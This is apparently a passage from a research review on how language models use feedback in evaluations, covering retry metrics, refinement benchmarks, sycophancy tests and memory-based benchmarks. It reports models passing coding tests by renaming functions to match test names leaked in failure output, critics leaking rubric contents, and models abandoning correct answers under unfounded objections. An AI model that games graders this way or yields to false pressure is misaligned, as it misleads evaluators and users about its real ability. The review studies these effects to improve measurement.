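Here α is the initial difficulty, c is the number of earlier items the person got right, and w is the number they got wrong. Each right answer lowers the difficulty by δ and each wrong one by γ. People learn as much from failures as from successes if δ and γ are equal, and only from successes if γ is zero. A negative δ or γ means that the operation gets harder, perhaps because of fatigue. Someone who starts with a 60% chance of a right answer, with δ and γ both at 0.1, would reach about 71% after five items.

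Unlike people, who can improve through practice alone, a language model can't improve during a no-feedback run, so δ and γ are both zero by design. In a paused run where the person writes a critique only after mistakes, γ is likely to be larger than δ.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which many tutoring programs use, treats a skill as something that a student either has or lacks. *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) describes its main quantities: the chance that the student has the skill at the start, the chance of acquiring it after each item, the chance of guessing right without it, and the chance of slipping despite having it. Suppose these are 20%, 30%, 25% and 10%. The expected score on the first item is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 38%. After one item, the chance of having the skill rises from 20% to 44%, so the expected score rises to about 54%. On the third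 item it is about 65%. Because the model accounts for guesses and slips, a single right or wrong answer doesn't prove whether the student has learned.

Test makers usually fit such models to the answers of many people. A benchmark run has one AI model and normally presents each item once, so a rise in the score could mean either that the model learned or that the later items were easier. Running the items in several orders distinguishes these explanations, because each item then appears both early and late.

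Deonovic and colleagues criticise both kinds of model for leaving out teaching. They compare knowledge tracing to firing a cannon, where the starting conditions almost entirely determine the path, and say a teacher is more like a pilot, who steers along the way. In a paused evaluation, the tester has a record of everything the person said and when. The tester could therefore use separate learning rates for verdicts and critiques, and estimate how much each kind of response contributed.

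## Experiments where the model retries the same item

When a model passes an item on a retry, the feedback may have helped, or the model may only have needed another try. In the experiments below, the feedback came from programs, language models or fixed messages. No person responded while the model was working.

### Trying again with feedback and without it

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compare two ways of using K attempts. For Pass@K, a standard measure, the model receives the same item K times and starts afresh each time. For Seq@K, the model also receives all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each, and stops as soon as an attempt passes. Over N items, both scores have the same form:

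(1/N) × Σ E[ max( V(y₁), V(y₂), …, V(y_K) ) ], summed over the N items

V(y) is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, so the maximum is 1 if any attempt passes. E stands for the average over the randomness in the model's answers. The measures differ only in what the model reads before it writes attempt t:

- Pass@K: the item x
- Seq@K: x, y₁, f₁, y₂, f₂, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁, where f is the feedback on an attempt

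Extra attempts help a lot even without feedback. A model with a 20% chance of passing on each fresh attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five (1 − 0.8⁵). To measure what feedback adds, a tester should therefore compare Seq@5 with Pass@5, not the single-attempt score.

The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks, although no benchmark includes every model. Two benchmarks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, cover programming and use automated tests to check whether the code works. The other five benchmarks cover following complex instructions (AdvancedIF), medical advice (HealthBench), research questions (ResearchRubrics), and two parts of CLBench, one on reasoning in a specialist domain and one on applying a system of rules. For these five, language models grade the answers against rubrics. After a failure, the model receives a verdict, details from the grader, or a critique by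 a language model with or without access to the rubric.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. In the domain-reasoning part of CLBench, no model passed more than about 14% of the items in five fresh attempts. Critiques raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 7% to 50%. On AdvancedIF, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest Pass@5 of seven models, at 50%, but it passed all 30 items when it received a verdict on each requirement in the rubric.

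Feedback can also narrow or widen the gap between models' scores. On AdvancedIF, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 33.3 points under Pass@5 to 6.7 under Seq@5. On HumanEval Pro, it grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 because some of the four models made far better use of details about failed tests.

Yen and colleagues simulated a buyer who wants a model to use with feedback, tries four models on ten HumanEval Pro items, and picks the best. The model chosen by Pass@5 later passed 70.8% of a separate group of items with feedback, while the model chosen by Seq@3 passed 96.8%. The Seq@3 trial also cost slightly less.

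Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, none of them in coding, Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a correlation of +0.68. Much of that correlation comes from the first attempt, which is made under nearly the same conditions in both. When Yen and colleagues compared only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation was −0.08. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and 11 of the 26 pairings gained nothing from fresh attempts, so the true relationship could be weakly positive or moderately negative. Either way, how much a model gains from resampling poorly predicts how much it will gain from feedback.

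### What the feedback had to contain

For the domain-reasoning items, Yen and colleagues listed the requirements that each first attempt failed. They took the later attempt that met the most requirements and counted how many of those failed requirements it met. The figures combine results from five models, each tested on 30 items.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
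|---|---|
| Nothing, with every attempt made afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and a verdict | 34.4% |
| Its earlier attempts and a critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier attempts and a critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Retries after a verdict did no better than fresh attempts. The difference was 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points worse to 5.8 points better. This is roughly as expected in theory, because a verdict gives little information when many answers are possible. It is more surprising that critiques written without the rubric didn't help, since they contained full explanations. However, the critic knew no more than the model about how answers would be graded.

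Verdicts did help with programming. This table shows the share of 40 HumanEval Pro items that each model passed within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Verdicts | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

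Sonnet gained 26 points from verdicts alone here and 17 on MBPP Pro. Gemini gained 8 and 10 points respectively, while the other two models barely changed. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed. A programmer can often find a bug by rereading the code, but an essay writer can't find a missing requirement that way if it is only in the rubric.

### Revisions that leave the fault in place

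Some failures after feedback are easy to spot because the model resubmits the same answer. In the coding experiments, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same code.

To find less obvious failures, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It labelled 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 44% as addressing all of it. People had read only a small set of examples, which the team used to write the labelling instructions. A second Claude model labelled a sample of the revisions and agreed with the first in 80% of cases, but agreement was lower on the domain-reasoning items. Claude models had also written some of the revisions.

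A revision can address all the feedback and still fail. Feedback that lists only current failures doesn't remind the model what it has to keep. In one item, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 numbered requirements. Its first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16, and by the fourth attempt it failed only requirement 4. The fifth attempt met requirement 4 but failed requirement 11 again, because GPT-5.2 proposed rewriting material that the grader expected it to refer to someone else.

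When Yen and colleagues replaced the record of earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on the domain-reasoning items, but it hardly changed on AdvancedIF or in coding. Two testers who give identical feedback could therefore get different scores if one shortens the history to save money.

### The critic has seen the marking scheme

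The jump from 36.8% to 73.8% may have happened because critics who could see the rubric passed on its contents instead of helping the model understand the subject. In the runs with the rubric, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each critiqued its own work and repaired more than three-quarters of its failed requirements, compared with fewer than 40% after verdicts. Neither had an outside expert to learn from, so the new information must have come from the rubric.

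In one item, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, as the rubric required, but gave the netball team as its reason. The answer failed because the rubric also required the refusal to mention the user's gender explicitly, a rule that teaches a model something about the grader but very little about coaching.

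In 15 of the original 100 items in the coding benchmarks, the tests called a function whose name did not appear in the instructions. Sonnet wrote a working function under another name, saw the expected name in the details of the failed test, and passed after renaming the function without changing its logic. Yen and colleagues removed these items from their main coding comparisons.

They acknowledge that detailed grader output and failed tests reveal part of what is being graded, and that Seq@K then "measures success with that information". The same must be true of critiques based on the rubric, although they don't mention those there. The score is still meaningful, because people who commission work often forget to write down some requirements and communicate them through feedback. But few people could supply a complete list of requirements that matches the grader's, so 73.8% is probably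 closer to an upper limit than to what a model would score with an ordinary reviewer's feedback.

The main comparisons also use small sets of 28 to 45 items. On a set of 30, one item is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score of 50% on 28 items has a standard error of about 9 points. Such scores are too imprecise to rank models that perform similarly, but sampling error of this size can't explain a rise from 7% to 50%.

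### How much comes from seeing the requirements

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers tested 34 models, giving each up to five turns per problem.

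In self-refinement, the model had to improve its answer without feedback and could decide to stop. In guided refinement, it received the checklist requirements that its last answer had failed. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
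| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, the models' scores changed little over five turns, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. With guidance, most of the improvement came quickly, and Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% on its second turn.

Lee and colleagues then gave two models the complete checklist but no feedback on their answers. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2%. For Gemini, knowing the requirements in advance accounts for 44.5 of the 63.4 points that separate guided refinement from self-refinement, or about 70%. For Llama, the share is about 67%.

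Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but can't identify what needs correcting. That could be a weakness of the models, or the requirements could have been impossible to guess from the question. Six experts with PhDs checked 854 of the requirements and judged 96.1% of them appropriate, which is some evidence for the first explanation. The checklists were therefore mostly reasonable, though a good answer might not have covered every point.

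In another version, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist. The models handled the faults they were told about well but had trouble with the rest. If a person comments on only two of four faults, the model probably won't find the other two.

The gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without feedback on synthetic examples with deliberately corrupted answers. Feedback raised the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. In RefineBench, by contrast, the smallest models gained least. Perhaps a small model can repair a fault planted in a decent answer but can't answer a hard question well, even when it knows the requirements.

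### Hints from a model that knows the solution

*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, presented by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, describes a test that works like a job interview. One language model, the interviewer, has a reference solution and is told to give another model the smallest hints it can. The second model revises its program, and the cycle repeats until the interviewer accepts the program or the attempts run out.

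The test uses 55 tasks from DevAI, a benchmark about building machine-learning programs. Each task has several requirements, and some depend on others. A program might have to load a set of tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. For m requirements, the score is

S = (1/m) × Σ g(rⱼ) × 1( every prerequisite of rⱼ is met ), summed over j = 1 to m

Here g(rⱼ) is 1 if the program meets requirement rⱼ and 0 if it doesn't. A program that can't load the tweets gets no credit for the later steps, however good the rest of the code is. One hint about loading the data can therefore let the program get credit for several other requirements.

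With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the average share of requirements met changed as follows.

| Model being interviewed | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 56% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 59% |

Two of these five older models did worse with hints. Rontogiannis and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping earlier fixes and writing out the whole program again, so its revisions were often incomplete. Seq@K can't measure this kind of damage because it stops at the first success and counts the item as passed, whereas the interview score depends on the final program. A tester who allows retries should report both scores.

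Poor hints are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Experts gave 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's hints an average rating of 4.32 out of 5. Most models gained very little when the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the interviewer.

Some hints were substantial. One named the file to change, the function to call, the dataset and the exact configuration to load. All the models improved most on requirements involving datasets and the software environment, where a missing name or location can block the rest of the task. Rontogiannis and colleagues recognise that a very specific hint can give away the solution, while a vague one may not help. Two interviewers who both try to give "minimal" hints may reveal different amounts.

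### When nearly complete feedback isn't enough

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found limits to how well models correct their answers, even when the critic had the right answer and, for some tasks, a complete worked solution. They gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick (both from early 2025), up to ten rounds of feedback on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. RefineBench, by contrast, might suggest that a strong model can fix almost anything once it is told what is wrong.

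The experiment compared three kinds of feedback:

- a verdict that the answer was wrong
- a critique by the model itself, written with access to the right answer
- a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, with the same access

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in a critique, but left intermediate steps visible. A critique could therefore show the model exactly where its calculation had gone wrong, while leaving the model to finish the calculation itself.

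Better feedback led to better results. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, Maverick eventually solved about 47% of the problems with verdicts and 73% with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it solved about 86% and 96.5%. Because GPQA is multiple-choice, a model could score highly just by eliminating wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two choices they had already been told were wrong, instead of working through the other options. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped, but models still fell short of the target, which is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of all the feedback it receives. The best models finished 15 to 25% below this target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA.

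The researchers had the language model o4-mini sort the remaining errors of the two Claude versions by cause. It attributed 62.8 to 100% of them, depending on the task and version, to "feedback resistance", where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to apply it. It attributed most of the others to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

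"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these errors. In one task, the models had to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers as if they were hexadecimal (base 16), and none reached 20% accuracy after ten rounds. A model that can't do this arithmetic will keep failing even if it accepts corrections, so a label based on its answers may not distinguish inability from resistance.

Jiang and colleagues tried to find out why the models stop improving, but they mostly ruled out possible causes and did not find an explanation. Models that were more confident in their first answers weren't less likely to correct them. Wrong answers were no harder to correct on familiar subjects than on obscure ones, and not much harder on problems with more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few badly written items aren't the cause.

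### Telling the model that a right answer is wrong

These retry experiments give the model another attempt only when its answer is wrong or incomplete, so they do little to penalize a model that abandons its answer whenever anyone objects. Such a model may appear to be learning from feedback when it is only yielding to the objection.

Testers can send the same objection after every answer, right or wrong, to check whether the model changes answers merely because they were challenged. The objection then contains no information about whether the answer is correct, so any change comes from the pressure or from thinking again. If the model also gives up many right answers, its successful retries are weaker evidence that it understood the feedback.

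*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested objections separately from the information that often comes with them. A program asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. The model got 119 right and 81 wrong. The program then tried several different replies to each of these first answers.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
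| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| The right answer | 57 | 10 |
| The right answer, with a statement that the model was wrong | 65 | 15 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

After an objection alone, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers but changed 60% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Stating the right answer worked almost as well without the objection as with it, so nearly all the benefit came from the information. Some right answers were marked wrong after the program supplied the right answer, but most of these cases seem to be scoring errors. The model also accepted a wrong answer about as readily as a right one, so the fact that it often corrected its answers when given the right one doesn't show that it checked what it was told.

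*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for chemistry models. When every answer received the same message that it was wrong, the models abandoned 22 to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones.

An objection can still do more good than harm. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when this happens. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

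Δ = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Objecting to every answer raises accuracy if the model's starting accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. Qwen3-4B, another small model, started at 66.0% on a set of multiple-choice questions. After a program replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. The break-even accuracy is 76%, so the same rates would lower accuracy on an easier test where the model started at 85%.

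Those figures come from runs in which the model could write up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before its second answer. With a limit of 96, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Lee argues that short limits hide a model's ability to correct itself. However, the model had to give its first answer as a single letter without reasoning, so some of the gain may come from letting it reason. A run that allowed the same amount of reasoning without an objection would show how much.

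Other studies found that models change their answers at widely different rates. *FlipFlop*, an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed only 4 to 11% of their answers after the same question, but 15 to 34% after explicit false claims. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave up a correct judgement in 18% of trials with false claims. The rate depends on the wording, the task and the model, so testers can't assume that a rate from another study applies to their own test. Most of these results come from small or older models, and the largest current models may change their answers less often.

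Making a model less likely to yield to unsupported suggestions can also make it worse at correcting its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small models yielded to an unsupported suggestion of a wrong answer, and how often they corrected a mistake after reading relevant evidence in a reference note. On average, the models yielded on 17.1 to 73.6% of their right answers and corrected 53.7 to 64.1% of their wrong ones. When the same evidence was phrased as the user's opinion, they corrected only 40.0 to 55.6%.

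Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, one Llama model yielded 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also used evidence to correct its mistakes 53.7 points less often. A benchmark that measured only yielding would have shown an improvement.

Real people sometimes object to right answers by mistake, and Tran's figures show roughly how much this matters. Suppose a person misjudges the same share e of the model's right and wrong answers, and objects only to those that seem wrong. If they object without giving an answer, the model gains 12 × (1 − e) answers and loses 71 × e. For a model that gives way this easily, such objections do more harm than good once e exceeds about 14%. If the person also states the answer they believe is right, the gain is 57 × (1 − e) and the loss 77 × e, which raises the limit to about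 43%. This second limit assumes that the person always knows the right answer when the model is wrong, and all the figures come from one small model answering trivia questions.

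## Experiments where feedback carries over to later items

In the retry experiments, the model received feedback on an item and then tried that item again. StreamBench instead tests whether feedback helps the model with later items, and newer benchmarks take much the same approach.

No person responded during any of the runs in this section. The feedback came from programs, test environments or language models.

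### One pass through StreamBench

One of StreamBench's seven datasets has 1,764 patient profiles, and the model has to choose one of 49 diagnoses for each. The steps for each patient are as follows:

1. The testing program searches the memory for up to 16 earlier patients with similar profiles, and puts them in the context with the diagnoses the model gave them.
2. The model gives its diagnosis, which counts towards the score.
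3. The program compares the diagnosis with the dataset's answer and returns 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
4. The program updates the memory and moves on to the next patient.

The model never gets a second try, and it never sees the right diagnosis if it was wrong.

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of updating the memory. One saves every attempt with a sentence stating whether it was correct. Another saves only the correct attempts. In a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku take turns answering and save their correct attempts in a shared memory. This table shows the percentage of items the models got right on six of the datasets.

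| Dataset | Nothing saved | Every attempt, with its verdict | Right attempts only | Right attempts, shared by three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 52.85 | 54.02 | 70.56 | 83.50 |
| Using software tools | 61.38 | 64.31 | 71.33 | 75.87 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 67.89 | 70.78 | 74.63 | 75.69 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 29.60 | 31.99 | 35.31 | 36.38 |
| Questions about several documents | 48.49 | 52.62 | 54.80 | 55.20 |
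| Python problems | 37.70 | 35.47 | 41.30 | 43.10 |

The last column comes from a single run, and the other columns are averages over the three models. These models are now old, but GPT-4o, a stronger model from later in 2024, showed the same pattern. Saving its correct attempts raised its score from 70.64% to 92.01% on diagnosis and from 54.90% to 59.40% on Python.

### Why the failures didn't help

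Saving only the correct attempts worked much better than saving every attempt with its verdict, even though it discards information. On diagnosis, the first method added nearly 18 points and the second added about one.

The theory of verdicts suggests a reason. If all 49 diagnoses were equally likely, the verdict "right" would provide 5.6 bits of information and "wrong" only 0.03. A right verdict confirms that a patient with this profile has this disease, so the model's attempt becomes a worked example. A wrong verdict leaves 48 possible diagnoses, and the failed attempt stays in the context, where the model may copy it.

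Wu and colleagues checked this by putting only wrong attempts in the context, each labelled as wrong. Performance got worse, and was sometimes lower than with no saved attempts. With only right attempts, the models consistently did better than with none.

A model that saves only its successes never saves an example of a disease it always misses. Sharing a memory between models can fill some of these gaps by giving each model the others' successes. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was good at recognising acute and allergic sinusitis but struggled with the chronic form, which Claude 3 Haiku could diagnose. Running the models with a shared memory cost no more than running one model of average price, since only one of them answered each item.

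A person who supplied the right diagnosis after every mistake would fill the gaps more directly. Wu and colleagues left testing feedback that includes right answers or written comments to future work, so StreamBench doesn't measure how much supplying the diagnosis would help.

### Mistakes beside the right answer

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested wrong answers that had the right answer next to them. They put eight worked examples in the model's context, in one of three forms:

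- the question and a right answer
- the question, a wrong answer and a right answer
- the question, a wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake and a right answer

GPT-4, rather than a human tutor, wrote the explanations, and weaker models produced the wrong answers. Seven models then solved new questions, corrected wrong answers, and judged whether answers or individual steps were right, using four sets of mathematics problems.

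Examples that included mistakes without explanations did better than those with explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and better than examples with only right answers in 85%. The average differences were modest. When the models solved new questions, their scores were 1.9 percentage points higher with unexplained mistakes than with explained ones, and 1.6 points higher than with right answers alone. When they corrected wrong answers, the advantages were 2.2 and 4.4 points, respectively.

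Extra text doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Alazraki and colleagues lengthened the version with only right answers from eight examples to fourteen, which made it about as long as the version with mistakes. The version with mistakes still did better in more than 80% of cases.

The models also seemed to infer what was wrong with the answers without being told. Four experts, who didn't know which kind of example each model had seen, rated 300 explanations that the models wrote while judging answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.01 when the examples included explanations, 0.98 when they included mistakes but no explanations, and 0.68 when they included only right answers.

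Here the explanation gave the model little new information, because the model already had a full right answer to compare with the wrong one. StreamBench's saved failures, by contrast, came with neither an explanation nor a right answer. In the retry experiments, critiques based on the rubric helped far more than verdicts, but those critiques contained requirements that the model could not find anywhere else.

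These results support writing a worked correct answer and saving it next to the model's attempt when a person has time to write only one thing after a mistake. They come from older models working on mathematics problems, where a reader can often find the mistake by comparing two calculations. Comparing two essays may reveal much less about why one failed. The eight examples also stayed the same throughout and showed other models' mistakes, so the experiment did not test whether a model learns from its own errors as they accumulate.

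### How much the items have in common

In StreamBench, saving correct attempts added 17.7 points on diagnosis but only 3.6 on Python problems. The most likely explanation is that the patients have more in common with each other than the Python problems do. With 1,764 patients and 49 diagnoses, each diagnosis comes up 36 times on average, so after a few hundred patients the memory often holds a similar case with the same answer. The Python problems come from Stack Overflow, and a program that solves one rarely solves another.

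Another result fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of correct examples instead of a growing memory, the diagnosis score rose to 60.98%, but the Python score fell to 33.33%. Even correct examples can lower a model's score if they have little to do with the item.

However, the model could read 16 saved attempts for diagnosis but only 4 for Python, because the longer Python items would not all have fitted into GPT-3.5 Turbo's context. This limit may account for some of the difference in gains.

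Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, measured how similar the tasks in each dataset are. They converted each task's text into a list of numbers, so that tasks with similar wording or meaning lie close together, and calculated how tightly each dataset's tasks cluster. They then compared this with the gain from ReMem, a method that lets the model reorganise its memory and discard entries before it acts. ReMem helped more on datasets with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

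Evo-Memory has only ten datasets, so the weaker correlation could be due to chance. The datasets with large gains also tended to involve many actions, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house (ALFWorld), while those with small gains consisted of single questions, such as the AIME mathematics problems. The kind of task, rather than similarity, may therefore explain the difference in gains.

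Across four simulated environments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 24% of tasks with the basic method and 78% with ReMem. But it reached 57% with a method that let it reason between actions without storing any procedures for later tasks. ReMem allows this kind of reasoning too, so the 54-point rise can't all come from memory of earlier tasks.

### Task order and saved failures

The feedback in Evo-Memory, as in StreamBench, signals whether the model succeeded. Wei and colleagues describe one of their comparisons as being about "feedback types", but they actually varied whether the memory kept failures as well as successes.

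ExpRAG, a simple method that retrieves similar past tasks, did much worse when it kept failures in memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 25% of the household tasks, compared with 59% in the main results. Letting the model discard bad entries, as ReMem does, didn't fully solve the problem. ReMem did slightly better than before with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Gemini its average over the household tasks and a set of simulated science experiments fell from 62% to 54%.

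The order of the tasks also affected the results. ExpRAG completed 57% of the household and science tasks when they were ordered from easy to hard, and 69% when they were ordered from hard to easy. For ReMem, the figures were 77% and 81%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model can reuse more of what it learned from a hard task than from an easy one. Two testers who ordered the tasks differently could therefore report ExpRAG scores 12 points apart.

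### Measuring the gain against the same system without memory

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran every system twice on the same items, once with its history and once starting afresh each time. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the CLBench used in the retry experiments.) The gain on item t is

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

where r is the reward, such as the accuracy of a forecast or the number of steps saved. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

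normalised gain = ( average r with history − average r without ) / ( maximum r − average r without )

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%.

The benchmark has six tasks, each with a hidden pattern that the model can discover only by working through the items. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. A system that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

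Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that there was something to learn. During the runs, feedback came from the tasks themselves, such as error messages, query results and scores.

Asawa and colleagues compared dedicated memory systems with "plain context", which keeps the whole history in the model's context. The table shows normalised gains for the three models they tested with more than one design.

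| Model | Plain context | Notepad that the model rewrites | Other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, ACE maintains a set of written strategies, and Claude Code and Codex are coding tools that shorten the history when it gets long. Plain context, the simplest method, produced the best result when used with Sonnet. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context, while ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context for less than half the gain. With Gemini, the notepad did slightly better than plain context, although the margins of error overlap.

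Plain context may have done well because it keeps details that a summary might lose. It also helped that each task has only tens of items. A history of several thousand items would eventually stop fitting into the context, and the system would have to choose what to keep.

Systems did not always use the available history well. Models often kept early, incorrect assumptions about a task despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In a task based on medical studies, none of the systems learned much, apparently because coincidental patterns in the data misled them.

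Asawa and colleagues also compared the gain on the first item after each change in a task with the gain on the items that followed. Sonnet with its notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes but adapted more slowly afterwards, while GPT-5.4 with plain context adapted quickly but carried over almost nothing useful. A single overall gain doesn't show this difference, which matters to a tester who plans to switch subjects during a run.

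Repeatedly rewriting a memory can also make it worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model kept condensing its saved text. The model's performance first rose, then fell below its level with no memory at all. The survey attributes the damage to the amount of rewriting rather than to any single bad entry.

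### When unrelated tasks share a memory

Most of these experiments keep one kind of task together. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, mixed six existing benchmarks, with 50 tasks from each, covering everyday apps, software tools, web research, expert questions, programming and customer support. They arranged the tasks in three ways:

- separate, with a new memory for each benchmark
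- in sequence, with one memory kept from each benchmark to the next
- shuffled, with one memory and all 300 tasks in random order

The system received no correct answers or official verdicts, so it had to judge its work from its own reflections and from what happened during the task, such as whether a program ran. This is weaker feedback than StreamBench provides, and much weaker than a knowledgeable person could give.

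The next table shows the average change in score across five memory methods, in percentage points, compared with the same model without memory.

| Model | Separate | In sequence | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.37 points with separate memories, 0.75 in sequence and 0.90 when shuffled. One point is about three tasks out of 300, so the difference between the sequential and shuffled results is too small to establish which is better.

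The choice of memory method made a clearer difference. ACE adds its strategies to the prompt for every task, whatever the subject. It gained an average of 2.28 points with separate memories but lost 1.26 points when the tasks were shuffled. Three other methods retrieve only entries relevant to the current task, which limits the harm that a note about customer support can do to a programming task. These methods did better with shuffled tasks than with separate memories.

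Even some of the larger gains are unreliable. With shuffled tasks, a retrieval method called A-Mem raised GPT-5.4's average from 45.8% to 50.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from the customer-support benchmark, where the score rose from 50% to 76%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points between runs.

Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 did worse because it solved too few tasks to fill its memory with useful experience. That is consistent with StreamBench's finding about failures, but three models are too few to establish a threshold. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially with plain context on *Continual Learning Bench*, where the tasks shared a pattern and the system observed its rewards. The small effects in AgentStream may therefore be due as much to the feedback and the mix of tasks as to the model.

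### Testing a lesson before keeping it

A lesson from one mistake may be useful straight away but wrong for later tasks. StepLearn, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, uses a new lesson immediately but tests it before carrying it over to other attempts. Suppose a system is shopping on a website and picks a product that breaks one of the customer's conditions. The procedure is roughly as follows:

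1. A program notices an informative event, such as an error, a change of page or several actions without progress.
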